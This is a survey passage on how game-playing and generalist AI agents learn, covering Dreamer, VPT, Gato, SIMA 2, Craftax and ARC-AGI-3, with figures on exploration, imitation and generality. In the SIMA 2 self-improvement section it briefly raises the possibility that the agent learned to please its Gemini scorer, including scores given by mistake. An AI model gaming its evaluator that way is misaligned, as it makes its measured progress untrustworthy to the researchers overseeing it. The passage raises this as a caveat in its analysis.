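Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, or about 58 days of play. Each agent played 64 copies of the game at once, so its training took only about nine days on a single graphics processor (GPU). Every agent found at least one diamond. The project page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* shows the first diamond, which came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play.

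The agents found diamonds within 58 days, but not reliably. By the end of training, according to the preprint, they got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. If every episode had lasted the full 30 minutes, each agent would have played about 2,800 episodes. Even at its final success rate throughout, it would have found a diamond in only about 11 of them.

The agents were much better at the earlier steps. Their average return was 9.1, so a typical episode reached about nine of the twelve milestones, roughly as far as the furnace. Three widely used algorithms without this kind of world model did worse with the same rewards. IMPALA averaged 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. Some of their runs reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

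### Did the milestones teach the route?

Nature reported in a headline that Dreamer had found diamonds "without being taught". In an online discussion of the article, *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught* (2025), one commenter objected that if you reward each necessary step, "you are teaching the AI how to do it". Another commenter thought that Dreamer had watched an explanatory video. Hafner replied that the agent gets only one point for each of the 12 items, so it still has a lot to discover by itself.

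The milestones don't specify which actions to take, so the agent has to discover that it needs to find a tree, that one log is not enough, that it must put the crafting table down before using it, and that iron lies underground. The three other algorithms had the same milestones and never found a diamond, so the rewards alone do not explain Dreamer's success.

But the milestones do break one very long search into twelve shorter ones, like the small rewards in the earlier example of a chain of choices. They also make up for Dreamer's short horizon. At a discount of 0.997, a reward five minutes away has about 0.0000015% of its weight. If the diamond gave the only reward, even an agent that knew the whole route would have almost no incentive to chop down its first tree.

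The published comparisons do not include a run rewarded only for the diamond, which would show how much the milestone rewards contributed. A much simpler test suggests that Dreamer would probably have failed without them. In Deep Sea, part of a set of small tests called BSuite, an agent finds the main reward only by making the same correct choice repeatedly, with nothing to guide it on the way. In the preprint, Hafner and colleagues report a score of 0.00 for Dreamer. An algorithm called Bootstrapped DQN scored a perfect 1.00. It keeps several estimates of the value of each action and follows one at a time, so it sticks with a plan long enough to find out whether it leads to the reward.

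Dreamer's diamonds show that an agent can solve hard exploration without curiosity, but only in tasks where the designers know some of the steps and can reward them. That is still a substantial result, because the steps are far apart and the world is new each time. Bootstrapped DQN's result on Deep Sea is stronger evidence that curiosity isn't necessary, because the agent gets no reward for novelty, though Deep Sea is a tiny world.

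### Most of the learning came from images

The reward is only a small part of what Dreamer learns from. At every step, the world model has to reproduce an image made up of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while the milestones provide at most 12 points of reward in 36,000 steps.

Hafner and colleagues used 14 tasks to measure how much Dreamer's world model benefits from predicting rewards and returns, and how much from reconstructing its observations. In one version, they stopped errors in predicting rewards and returns from changing the model's internal representations. In the other, they blocked the reconstruction errors instead, and performance fell much further. Most earlier reinforcement learning algorithms, by contrast, learned their representations mainly from reward.

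Dreamer learns most of what it knows about how its world looks and behaves by predicting observations, which would work just as well if there were no task. The reward determines which actions it comes to prefer. "Trained only on task rewards" is therefore a misleading description of Dreamer, though it is close to correct about the rewards Dreamer receives.

Dreamer's world model also helps when rewards are scarce. An agent that learns only from reward learns almost nothing from an attempt that scores zero, but the world model still learns things like what a tree looks like and what happens when the agent walks off a cliff. When a reward comes, the agent already has a good description of the situation that led to it, so it probably needs fewer examples to learn from the reward.

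The world model can learn only from what the agent encounters. Dreamer relies on milestone rewards and some randomness, rather than curiosity, to find new experiences.

### An earlier agent with a bonus for new items

Before Dreamer, researchers had made progress in Minecraft with a method much closer to curiosity. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent at OpenAI to fetch any of 107 items on request, from dirt to diamond tools. When they chose the requests at random, the agent learned to get only 17 items more than 5% of the time. Most requests were far too hard, so most of its practice was wasted.

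They then added a bonus for obtaining new items within an episode, regardless of what the agent had been asked for. This helped substantially, and more so when they removed the bonus for items the agent could already get reliably. Finally, they chose requests by learning progress, measured as the difference between a recent average of the success rate and a slower-moving one. With all of these changes, the agent learned to get 82 items. The researchers plotted only one run per method, because a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, but they found little variation between runs, so a gap this large between methods is unlikely to be chance.

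The curriculum also avoids a weakness in filters like XLand's, which select tasks of middling difficulty. An agent can get jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate will stay at 20% even after it has learned the task perfectly. A filter based on middling success would keep selecting this task, but one based on learning progress would drop it. Kanitscheider and colleagues also count a fall in success as progress, so the agent returns to tasks it is starting to forget. Without this, it repeatedly forgot and relearned how to get many of the items.

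The bonus for new items is much like Dreamer's milestones, since both reward an agent for getting an item it has not yet had in that episode. Kanitscheider and colleagues call theirs an exploration bonus and relate it to curiosity, while Hafner and colleagues present the milestones as the task. The main difference is that the bonus covered all the items the agent had yet to master, whichever one it had been asked for, while Dreamer's designers picked 12 that lead to a diamond. If Dreamer were rewarded for every new item in the game, its reward would be hard to distinguish from curiosity about items. Calling the milestones extrinsic is reasonable, but they partly serve as an exploration bonus.

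### Learning from human video

OpenAI next relied on people to do the exploring. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) started with about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet and kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while a program logged their inputs. They then trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this play to infer the actions from the images. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the network also receives the frames that follow the action.

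They then trained a policy by behavioural cloning, copying the recorded actions with no reward. This stage took about nine days on 720 GPUs. The policy could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training with reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which take a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

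VPT used a mouse and keyboard as people do, without faster block breaking or one-step crafting. Baker and colleagues found it nearly impossible for an agent to learn from scratch even to collect logs this way. VPT's control problem was therefore much harder than Dreamer's, so comparing its 720 GPUs with Dreamer's one is unfair to VPT. VPT doesn't contradict claims about curiosity, because the people in its videos were presumably curious.

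### Dreamer 4 and the return of human data

Unlike Dreamer, which learned from scratch, its successor Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by people OpenAI had paid (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It didn't play the game until the researchers tested it. Learning from recordings matters for robots, which could break things or hurt someone while learning by trial and error.

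Training had three stages. A large world model first learned to predict the recordings. The agent then learned to copy the players' actions on 20 labelled tasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace, and to predict when each task was complete. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model using the predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the copied behaviour. This penalty replaced the entropy term, which encourages random variation in the agent's actions.

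| | VPT, after reinforcement learning | Dreamer, third version | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | about 70,000 hours of web video, plus paid play | none | 2,541 hours |
| The agent's own play | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | none |
| Controls | mouse and keyboard | 25 actions, with fast block breaking and one-step crafting | mouse and keyboard |
| Best result | diamond tools | diamonds in 0.4% of 30-minute episodes | diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

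Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes, too few for a precise estimate of its success rate. Its results on earlier steps are clearer evidence that practice in imagination helps. Before that practice, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes and never found a diamond. Afterwards, it made the pickaxe in 29.0% of episodes and usually reached each milestone sooner.

Dreamer 4 got even more help with the steps toward diamonds than its predecessor. During the test, it received its tasks from a fixed list that began with mining 10 logs, crafting 20 planks, and crafting and placing a table, and ended with mining diamonds. Hafner and colleagues also tested two versions of an agent that used the same world model and learned by copying. The version given tasks from the list made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for the version given no tasks. They suggest,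 as one direction for future work, an agent that discovers its own intermediate goals for long tasks.

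## What do Gato and SIMA show, given that they learned from examples?

VPT and Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft partly by copying people. Gato and SIMA also learned by copying, but across many games and tasks, so each single network can do a much wider range of things than any one Dreamer agent. Learning by copying makes it harder to tell what their competence depends on.

### Turning everything into one sequence

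Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 1.2 billion weights. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for small pieces of data, and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues converted each kind of data in its own way:

- Text becomes fragments of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses become numbers from 0 to 1,023.
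- Joint angles and motor commands are first scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They then go into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.
- Images become squares of 16 × 16 pixels in reading order, and a small network converts each square into the format that the transformer uses for tokens.

A motor command of 0.3, for example, lies 65% of the way from −1 to 1. It falls into bin 665, so its token is 32,665. For each time step, the sequence contains the agent's observations, then a separator, then its actions.

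Training lowers this quantity:

L = −Σ m · log p(token | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability that Gato gave to the token that actually came next, and m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. If Gato gave the recorded button press a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the total, but at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training therefore makes Gato more likely to do what the recorded player did. The formula contains no reward, and because m is 0 for images, Gato, unlike Dreamer, doesn't learn to predict what it will see.

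Many tasks look alike at first, so Gato must be shown which one to perform. In the tests, the researchers prompted it with part of a successful demonstration. Gato can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image can use more than a hundred, so its input sometimes covers only a few past steps.

### Who taught Gato?

About 85% of Gato's training examples came from control tasks, such as games and robot movements, and the rest were text and captioned images. Most of the control examples were recordings of other AI agents trained by reinforcement learning. For Atari, the team trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million steps, using Muesli, the algorithm behind AdA, and kept about 20,000 episodes from each. Similar specialist agents produced the data for simulated walkers and 3D mazes. The data for BabyAI, a set of instruction-following puzzles on a grid, came instead from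 a program with access to hidden information about the puzzle, and the data for four robot-arm tasks came from an agent that had learned from human demonstrations.

The researchers recorded many of these agents while they were still learning, so a lot of the episodes were poor. They found that it worked well to train Gato only on episodes with a return of at least 80% of the best average the teacher could sustain. If that average was 100 points, they left out an episode worth 79. Rewards therefore influenced Gato twice, because they were used to train its teachers and then to select which of their episodes it copied.

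Reed and colleagues mention no curiosity reward for any of the agents Gato learned from when they describe its data. So in most of its control tasks, Gato copied skills that specialists had learned from task rewards. This is some evidence that task rewards can teach each of these skills separately, but not that they can produce a generalist, because Gato itself didn't learn from them.

### How close did it come to its teachers?

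On more than 450 tasks, Gato scored over half as well as the teacher, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 100. Its averages varied a great deal between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| BabyAI | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab, 3D mazes | 91.4 |
| Meta-World, simulated robot arm | 87.0 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 68.0 |
| Control Suite, simulated bodies, from joint readings | 63.6 |
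| Atari, 51 standard games | 30.9 |
| Control Suite, from images | 26.3 |

Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. The teachers that produced the training examples had also scored below the average human on the other seven games, so the Atari-only network reached human level only where its teachers had. The teacher's level isn't a strict limit, though. After extra training on 100 or 1,000 demonstrations of block stacking, Gato did better than the policy that had produced them.

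The researchers also held out four tasks to see whether broad training would help Gato learn something new. Showing it a demonstration made little difference in early tests, so they fine-tuned its weights on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of each task, using a smaller version of Gato to save computing. Training on all the data beforehand worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a robot assembly task. Training on other mazes alone worked just as well for collecting apples in a maze. In Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training did best. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because boxing looks too different from everything else in the data.

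The best evidence for transfer came from a real robot arm. In Gato's training data, the robot always put the red block on the blue one. The researchers then trained Gato further on 500 human demonstrations of putting blue on green, plus some simulated ones. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's broad experience helped, but it still needed people to show it the new task. AdA, by contrast, can work out an unfamiliar task from its own attempts, although only within XLand.

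Gato's selected examples may be part of the reason. An agent that has only seen successful episodes copies what its teachers found by exploring but little of how they explored, so it has few chances to learn what to do when it doesn't know the answer.

*RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to 253 robot tasks and partly reduced the need for demonstrations. People operated the robot remotely to record 100 to 1,000 examples of a new task. The network trained on these, then generated more examples for the next round of training.

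### SIMA 1: copying people in commercial games

SIMA learned from recordings of people playing in more than ten 3D environments, as *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* describes. These included commercial games such as No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets, and Goat Simulator 3, in which they cause havoc as a goat. Some people played freely, and the team later added written instructions to match what they had done. Others worked in pairs, with one telling the other what to do. The agent saw only the screen and an instruction, and it acted through a keyboard and mouse.

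SIMA 1 learned by behavioural cloning and was also trained to predict when a task was complete. Two of its components had already learned from images and video outside the project. SIMA 1 received no reward and had no access to the games' internal data. A person could do most of its tasks, such as "go to your ship" or "cut the potato", in about ten seconds.

To make the agent respond more strongly to its instructions, the researchers computed its action preferences with and without the instruction and then exaggerated the difference. If the instruction "turn left" made the agent slightly more likely to press the left key, this step increased that likelihood further.

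Training on many games helped SIMA 1, which did 67% better on average than agents that had each trained on a single environment. The researchers also trained agents on all environments but one and tested them on the one left out. These agents could usually handle general instructions, such as going down a hill, but not the special features of the new game. Goat Simulator 3 is the cleanest test, because even the image-processing parts of the network had never trained on it. The agent that was new to the game did about as well as the agent trained only on that game. This result is weaker because the team had relatively little data for Goat Simulator 3, which limited the agent trained only on it.

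On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA 1 succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players. The judges were strict and failed players who did something unnecessary first. An agent trained and tested without any instructions still succeeded 11% of the time. It couldn't know what the task was, so it must have succeeded by doing what players tend to do in such situations. An agent can therefore occasionally seem competent at a task just by copying people's habits.

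### SIMA 2: a language model that plays

Bolton and colleagues built SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. SIMA 2 can reason in words before acting and talk to the user. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red house.

Most of its training data came from recordings of human play. These contain no reasoning, so a larger Gemini model added thoughts and dialogue to a small set of good examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check, each with a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a test for success. To get most of these tasks, the team placed people at random points in a game and asked them to explore and suggest things to do. The team removed tasks that people couldn't finish in time. Some tasks also gave extra rewards meant to make the agent follow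 instructions more closely.

SIMA 2 is therefore the first agent in this family that learned partly from task rewards. How much these rewards contributed to its play is unknown, because Bolton and colleagues compare the agent before and after reinforcement learning only on tests of coding, mathematics and science. After both training stages, it scored 8.4%, 15.4% and 19.5% lower on these tests, respectively, than the original Gemini model.

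Across its ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. But the players had the same time limits as SIMA 2, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 was weakest at combat and gathering resources. Gemini models without SIMA 2's training had success rates of only 3.2% (Flash-Lite) and 7.0% (the larger Pro version), even after the team had worked on their prompts. Extensive knowledge of the world from text was not enough to play, so SIMA 2 must have learned most of its practical skill from human play, task rewards or both.

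The team left two games out of training entirely: ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, where it used 50 types of task. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least one task in 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA 1 did so in two. On their first attempts, people who were new to the games completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks.

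These games were new to SIMA 2, but not completely unfamiliar. Gemini's training data probably included a lot about Minecraft. Less had been written about ASKA, which came out in an early version in 2024, but SIMA 2 had trained on Valheim, another Viking survival game with gathering, crafting and building. A third game, The Gunk, was less familiar because the player clears slime with a suction device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It inferred from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it had to hold down the mouse button.

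### Practice without human players

Bolton and colleagues then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without any human recordings of the game. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts, and the process repeated.

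The researchers first used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, to measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks. SIMA 2 at first passed less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in ASKA.

The comparison with people depends on the same Gemini scoring that the agent had trained on, so the agent may have learned to do whatever Gemini scores highly, including things it scores highly by mistake. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences between pairs of videos. The score measured more than success, and unnecessary actions lowered it. A person who wandered off to look at something could therefore have lost points.

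A second experiment is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself. This time Gemini chose the tasks, and the researchers asked it to focus on skills needed to advance. It gave SIMA 2 extra practice with ASKA's unusual crafting menu because the agent was doing badly there. After this training, the agent built a shelter within an hour while following people's instructions. Neither SIMA 1 nor the original SIMA 2 got nearly as far.

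The team also ran the loop in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces a navigable scene from a description. SIMA 2 practised finding things in cities, and its scores, again given by Gemini, rose on nearly all of those tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

The loop contains no reward for novelty or surprise, so it shows that a capable agent can learn new skills in an unfamiliar game without one, but not that an untrained agent could. SIMA 2 already passed some of the tasks at the start, and a score out of 100 can give credit for partial success, so the agent never faced anything like the chain of ten choices with a single reward at the end. Gemini also chose the tasks, which partly served the purpose that curiosity is supposed to serve. A later section discusses this possibility.

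Whether SIMA 2 set its own goals depends on what counts as the agent. One model chose the tasks and a separate one played, but both were versions of Gemini. Someone who counts the whole system as one agent could reasonably call it autotelic.

### Generalist agents in 2026

Researchers have since extended this approach to robots. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a now common design, the vision-language-action model. Like SIMA 2, such a model starts from a network trained on images and text, but it learns to act from large collections of robot recordings. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest model of this type. The company has also replaced the model that generated SIMA 2's practice worlds with the one introduced in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026).

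General-purpose models have also begun to act without a training stage like SIMA 2's. According to Dong and colleagues, evaluations in 2026 showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 sending low-level commands directly to robots with their weights unchanged, although they were worse at handling objects than at other tasks. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models' training included robot data. The very low scores of the untuned Gemini models in 2025 may therefore be due more to those particular models than to a limit on what a language model can learn from general training.

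In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four copies of a general-purpose Google model were told only to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, and succeeded after 27 hours. They chose their own intermediate steps and divided the work among themselves, whereas Dreamer relied on milestone rewards. But they played by writing 2,783 programs for a software library that operates Minecraft characters, rather than through a screen and keyboard. They also died 605 times, and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the game was set to Easy. The agents probably knew the route to the dragon from text written by human players.

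### Competent without drives, or copying those who have them?

Gato and SIMA can do many things, though nobody rewarded them for novelty, food or company. This may be evidence that general competence doesn't need drives. It could also be that they only reproduce behaviour that drives produced in people, or that rewards produced in other agents.

Both descriptions can be true of the same agent. An agent may not need curiosity to use a skill, even if somebody had to be curious to discover it, just as a person can follow a recipe without sharing its inventor's interest in food. Gato and SIMA 1 are good evidence that an agent can carry out a wide range of tasks without being given a drive of its own. But the necessity claims set out earlier are mostly about how an agent first becomes competent, and for those claims it matters a great deal that both agents learned by copying.

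Learning from examples matters most for exploration. An agent with one recording of the solution to the chain of ten choices can copy all ten and does not need to search. Both earlier claims about curiosity exclude agents that learned from such examples, so Gato, SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 cannot be counterexamples to either.

The argument that agents trained by imitation benefit from human drives should rest on the players' whole lives rather than their motives during recording. SIMA's players were paid, and many were following another person's instructions, so their immediate reasons for acting were often extrinsic. But they could find their way around a strange planet in No Man's Sky because they had spent years exploring real places and other games, and curiosity presumably played a part in that. Nobody can collect recordings from people who grew up without curiosity, so human data can't show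 whether it was necessary.

The argument is different for Gato, because most of its control data came from agents trained on task rewards. Even if Gato borrowed its competence at each separate game, it borrowed mainly from agents that also had no known curiosity reward. But each of those agents knew only one task or a limited family of tasks, and people chose which agents to train and combined their recordings.

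### What would tell the two apart?

The simplest way to separate what these agents copied from what they can learn for themselves would be to change their teachers. Researchers could train one set of Gato's specialists with a curiosity reward and another without, match the two sets for score, and train a new generalist on recordings of each. If the two generalists learned held-out tasks equally well, the curiosity reward would have given no benefit beyond its effect on the teachers' scores. The researchers would have to keep some failed episodes, because selecting only the best ones could remove the behaviour they wanted to compare.

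A similar comparison is possible with SIMA. In free play, the players decided what to look at and try. The team could instead record players following instructions chosen by a program, and compare an agent trained on those recordings with one trained on the same amount of free play. If the free-play agent did better in new games, that would suggest that the players' own choices had taught it something useful.

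The most direct test could be to run the self-improvement loop on SIMA 2, on a Gemini model that had never seen gameplay, and on a network with random weights, giving all three the same tasks and scores. If only SIMA 2 improved, the task rewards would have been building on skills that came from people. If the random network also became competent, that would be strong evidence for learning from task rewards, although the tasks and scores would still come from a model trained on human writing.

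Another useful test would be a game whose rules no one had played or written about, especially if ordinary gaming habits led to failure. An agent that mostly copies should do badly at first and keep making the same mistakes, while one that has learned how to learn should improve. XLand 2.0's hidden rules already test AdA in roughly this way. AdA's teacher also learned from task rewards, so AdA's success is much stronger evidence of what agents can learn from such rewards than Gato's or SIMA 1's is, even though AdA's world is far narrower than theirs.

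## How general is the competence of these agents?

"General" has at least four meanings, so it isn't obvious whether AdA or SIMA 2 is the more general agent. AdA can work out an unfamiliar puzzle within minutes, but only in XLand. SIMA 2 can start playing a game it has never seen, though it mostly carries out short instructions in such games.

### Four meanings of "general"

An agent may count as general because it can do many tasks it was trained on. Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, is the clearest example. But an agent that had memorised a separate routine for each task would count as equally general by this standard.

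An agent may also do well on new tasks from the generator that made its training tasks, as the XLand agents and AdA did. Memorised answers can't explain this success, but the new tasks are still of the same kind as the training tasks.

New kinds of task, which the training generator could not have produced, are harder. Some of the hand-made XLand tasks were of this kind, including one with a pyramid on a floor that no ramp reached. The games that Bolton and colleagues left out of SIMA 2's training are a broader test.

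In its most demanding sense, general competence means learning quickly in a new domain, where the rules, the observations and perhaps the controls are all different. Someone who has never seen chess can learn to play legally, though badly, in an afternoon. None of the five systems has clearly shown this ability. AdA learns quickly, but its network takes XLand images and goals as input and outputs XLand commands, so its designers would have to retrain it before it could make a chess move. SIMA 2 became much better at ASKA through practice, but this took several rounds of further training.

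### Why 10⁴⁰ tasks can be a narrow domain

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of generality in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score a policy π by adding up its results in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so an environment whose shortest program is one bit longer counts half as much. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula is a definition rather than a practical test.

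The formula helps explain why a huge number of tasks need not make a domain broad. XLand 2.0 has about 10⁴⁰ tasks, or roughly 2¹³³, so it takes about 133 bits to pick one. A program for one task therefore consists of the simulator, which all the tasks share, plus about 133 bits. Each task has 2⁻¹³³ times the weight of the simulator, so all of them together weigh about as much as the simulator alone. Doubling the number of tasks would add one bit to each task's program and halve its weight, so the total would stay the same. This is approximate, because some tasks have shorter descriptions than others.

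A combination lock with 40 dials of ten digits also has 10⁴⁰ settings, but a person who can set one combination can set any of them. Designers could broaden such a domain only by adding something that requires a different skill.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which presents a set of puzzle games discussed below, describes how its designers checked whether two games were too similar. They probably were if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Most pairs of XLand tasks would fail this check, since one program that reads the goal and then finds, carries and places the right objects could solve both with no extra code.

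### Counting what the agent already knew

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on how well an agent does, not on how it came to do well. A chess program with a stored reply to every position would score the same at chess as a program that had learned to play equally well from ten games.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, objected to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and levels of skill, his formula has this form:

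efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when a solution that works in the practice situations would fail in the test. For the chess program with stored replies, the difficulty is zero and the built-in knowledge is very large, so its efficiency is zero however well it plays.

AdA looks much less impressive by this measure than its speed suggests, because the formula also includes its long training in similar worlds. Chollet's quantities are as hard to compute as Legg and Hutter's, so researchers hold some of them roughly constant, for example by choosing games that nobody has played and counting the moves each player needs.

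### The five systems side by side

| System | One agent or one algorithm? | What the researchers held out | Best result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents | one agent | worlds and games from the same generator, and some hand-made tasks | some reward on 95% of test tasks | plans in which one mistake is final |
| AdA | one agent | worlds and hidden rules from the same generator, and some hand-made tasks | about as quick to improve as people on 30 tasks | situations that are very rare in XLand |
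| Gato | one agent | four tasks | over half its teacher's score on more than 450 training tasks | new tasks without further training |
| SIMA 2 | one agent | whole games | success in 26 of 50 types of Minecraft task | combat and gathering resources |
| Dreamer | one algorithm | no tasks, though each Minecraft world was new | the same settings on more than 150 tasks | distant rewards with nothing on the way |

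The results in this table can't be used to rank the systems. The XLand agents scored 95% and SIMA 2 scored 26 out of 50, but SIMA 2 was tested on a game by other designers, with other rules. An agent tends to score lower the further a test is from its training, so the more general of two agents can easily have the lower score. A fair comparison would require a test that none of the agents' designers had in mind.

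### Craftax: learning an unfamiliar game from scratch

In 2021, Danijar Hafner, the lead author of Dreamer, published Crafter, a 2D version of Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. The map is new in every episode, and the player sees only a small area of it. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times faster. They also built a much harder game, Craftax, which adds elements of the dungeon game NetHack and has nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies.

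Agents start with no knowledge of these games and train on the same game they are tested on. Craftax therefore tests learning algorithms such as Dreamer, but it doesn't measure whether an agent can apply its skills to something new.

The usual limit is one million steps, a hundredth of what Dreamer had in Minecraft. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained partly on its real experience and partly on sequences generated by a world model. In the preprint, the agent got 67.4% of the maximum reward, compared with 53.2% for Dreamer's third version and 65.0% for human experts. In the published version, its score rose to 69.66%.

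It would be an exaggeration to say that the agent plays better than people. The human figure comes from five experts playing the original Crafter, with a reported spread of 10.5 points either way. There is also a second measure, on which the agent did far worse than the experts:

S = exp((1/N) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the player earned achievement i, and N is the number of achievements. If there were only two achievements, a player who always earned one and never the other would score √(101 × 1) − 1, or about 9%, while a player who earned each half the time would score 50%, even though both players average 50%. On this measure, the preprint's agent scored 27.9%, Dreamer 14.5% and the experts 50.5%. The agent must have earned the easier achievements very reliably and some of the others hardly ever.

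Part of the agent's lead over Dreamer comes from a choice that suits Craftax-Classic, so the best algorithm for this game isn't necessarily the most general one. Each image in the game is a grid of tiles seven pixels wide, and Dedieu and colleagues cut the image into pieces of that size for the world model. When they used pieces nine pixels wide, the reward fell to 45.6%, lower than Dreamer's.

Full Craftax is still much harder: the same method got 5.4% of the maximum reward after a million steps. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent known at the time averaged 18% without that limit on training. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) has since improved on Dedieu and colleagues' world model in both games by changing one step in how the model produces its predictions.

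### ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests finished agents on games they have not practised. It has 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, so players can learn the basics, and later levels combine several mechanics. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and even conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of other games would help as little as possible.

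The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the agent takes a moves, it gets (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for agents that are much faster than people. An agent that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recruited 486 members of the public to play candidate games, with ten people trying each one. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished each game. This doesn't show that a typical person can finish them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed it.

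In March 2026 the best language model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Its successor Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* later lists 30.16% for Anthropic's Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

These figures depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and its moves back to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give results for both:

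| Model | Standard harness | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models that could solve the games to still need more moves than people. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that smaller agents, built on an open model and run on a single graphics processor without internet access, scored 75.56% on the public competition leaderboard. These agents tried short series of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

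This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can quickly learn games with unfamiliar rules. The games tested have small, turn-based worlds in which the same move in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says that, because of these limits, GPT-6 Astra's score is not proof of general intelligence. Faisal reports that a fourth test, about inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027.

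The ARC Prize Foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, and writes that the agent must choose a target from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But the standard instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model only has to find out what counts as winning, so the test doesn't really require an intrinsic drive. The human players also had an outside incentive of five dollars for each game they solved.

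### Older games for language models

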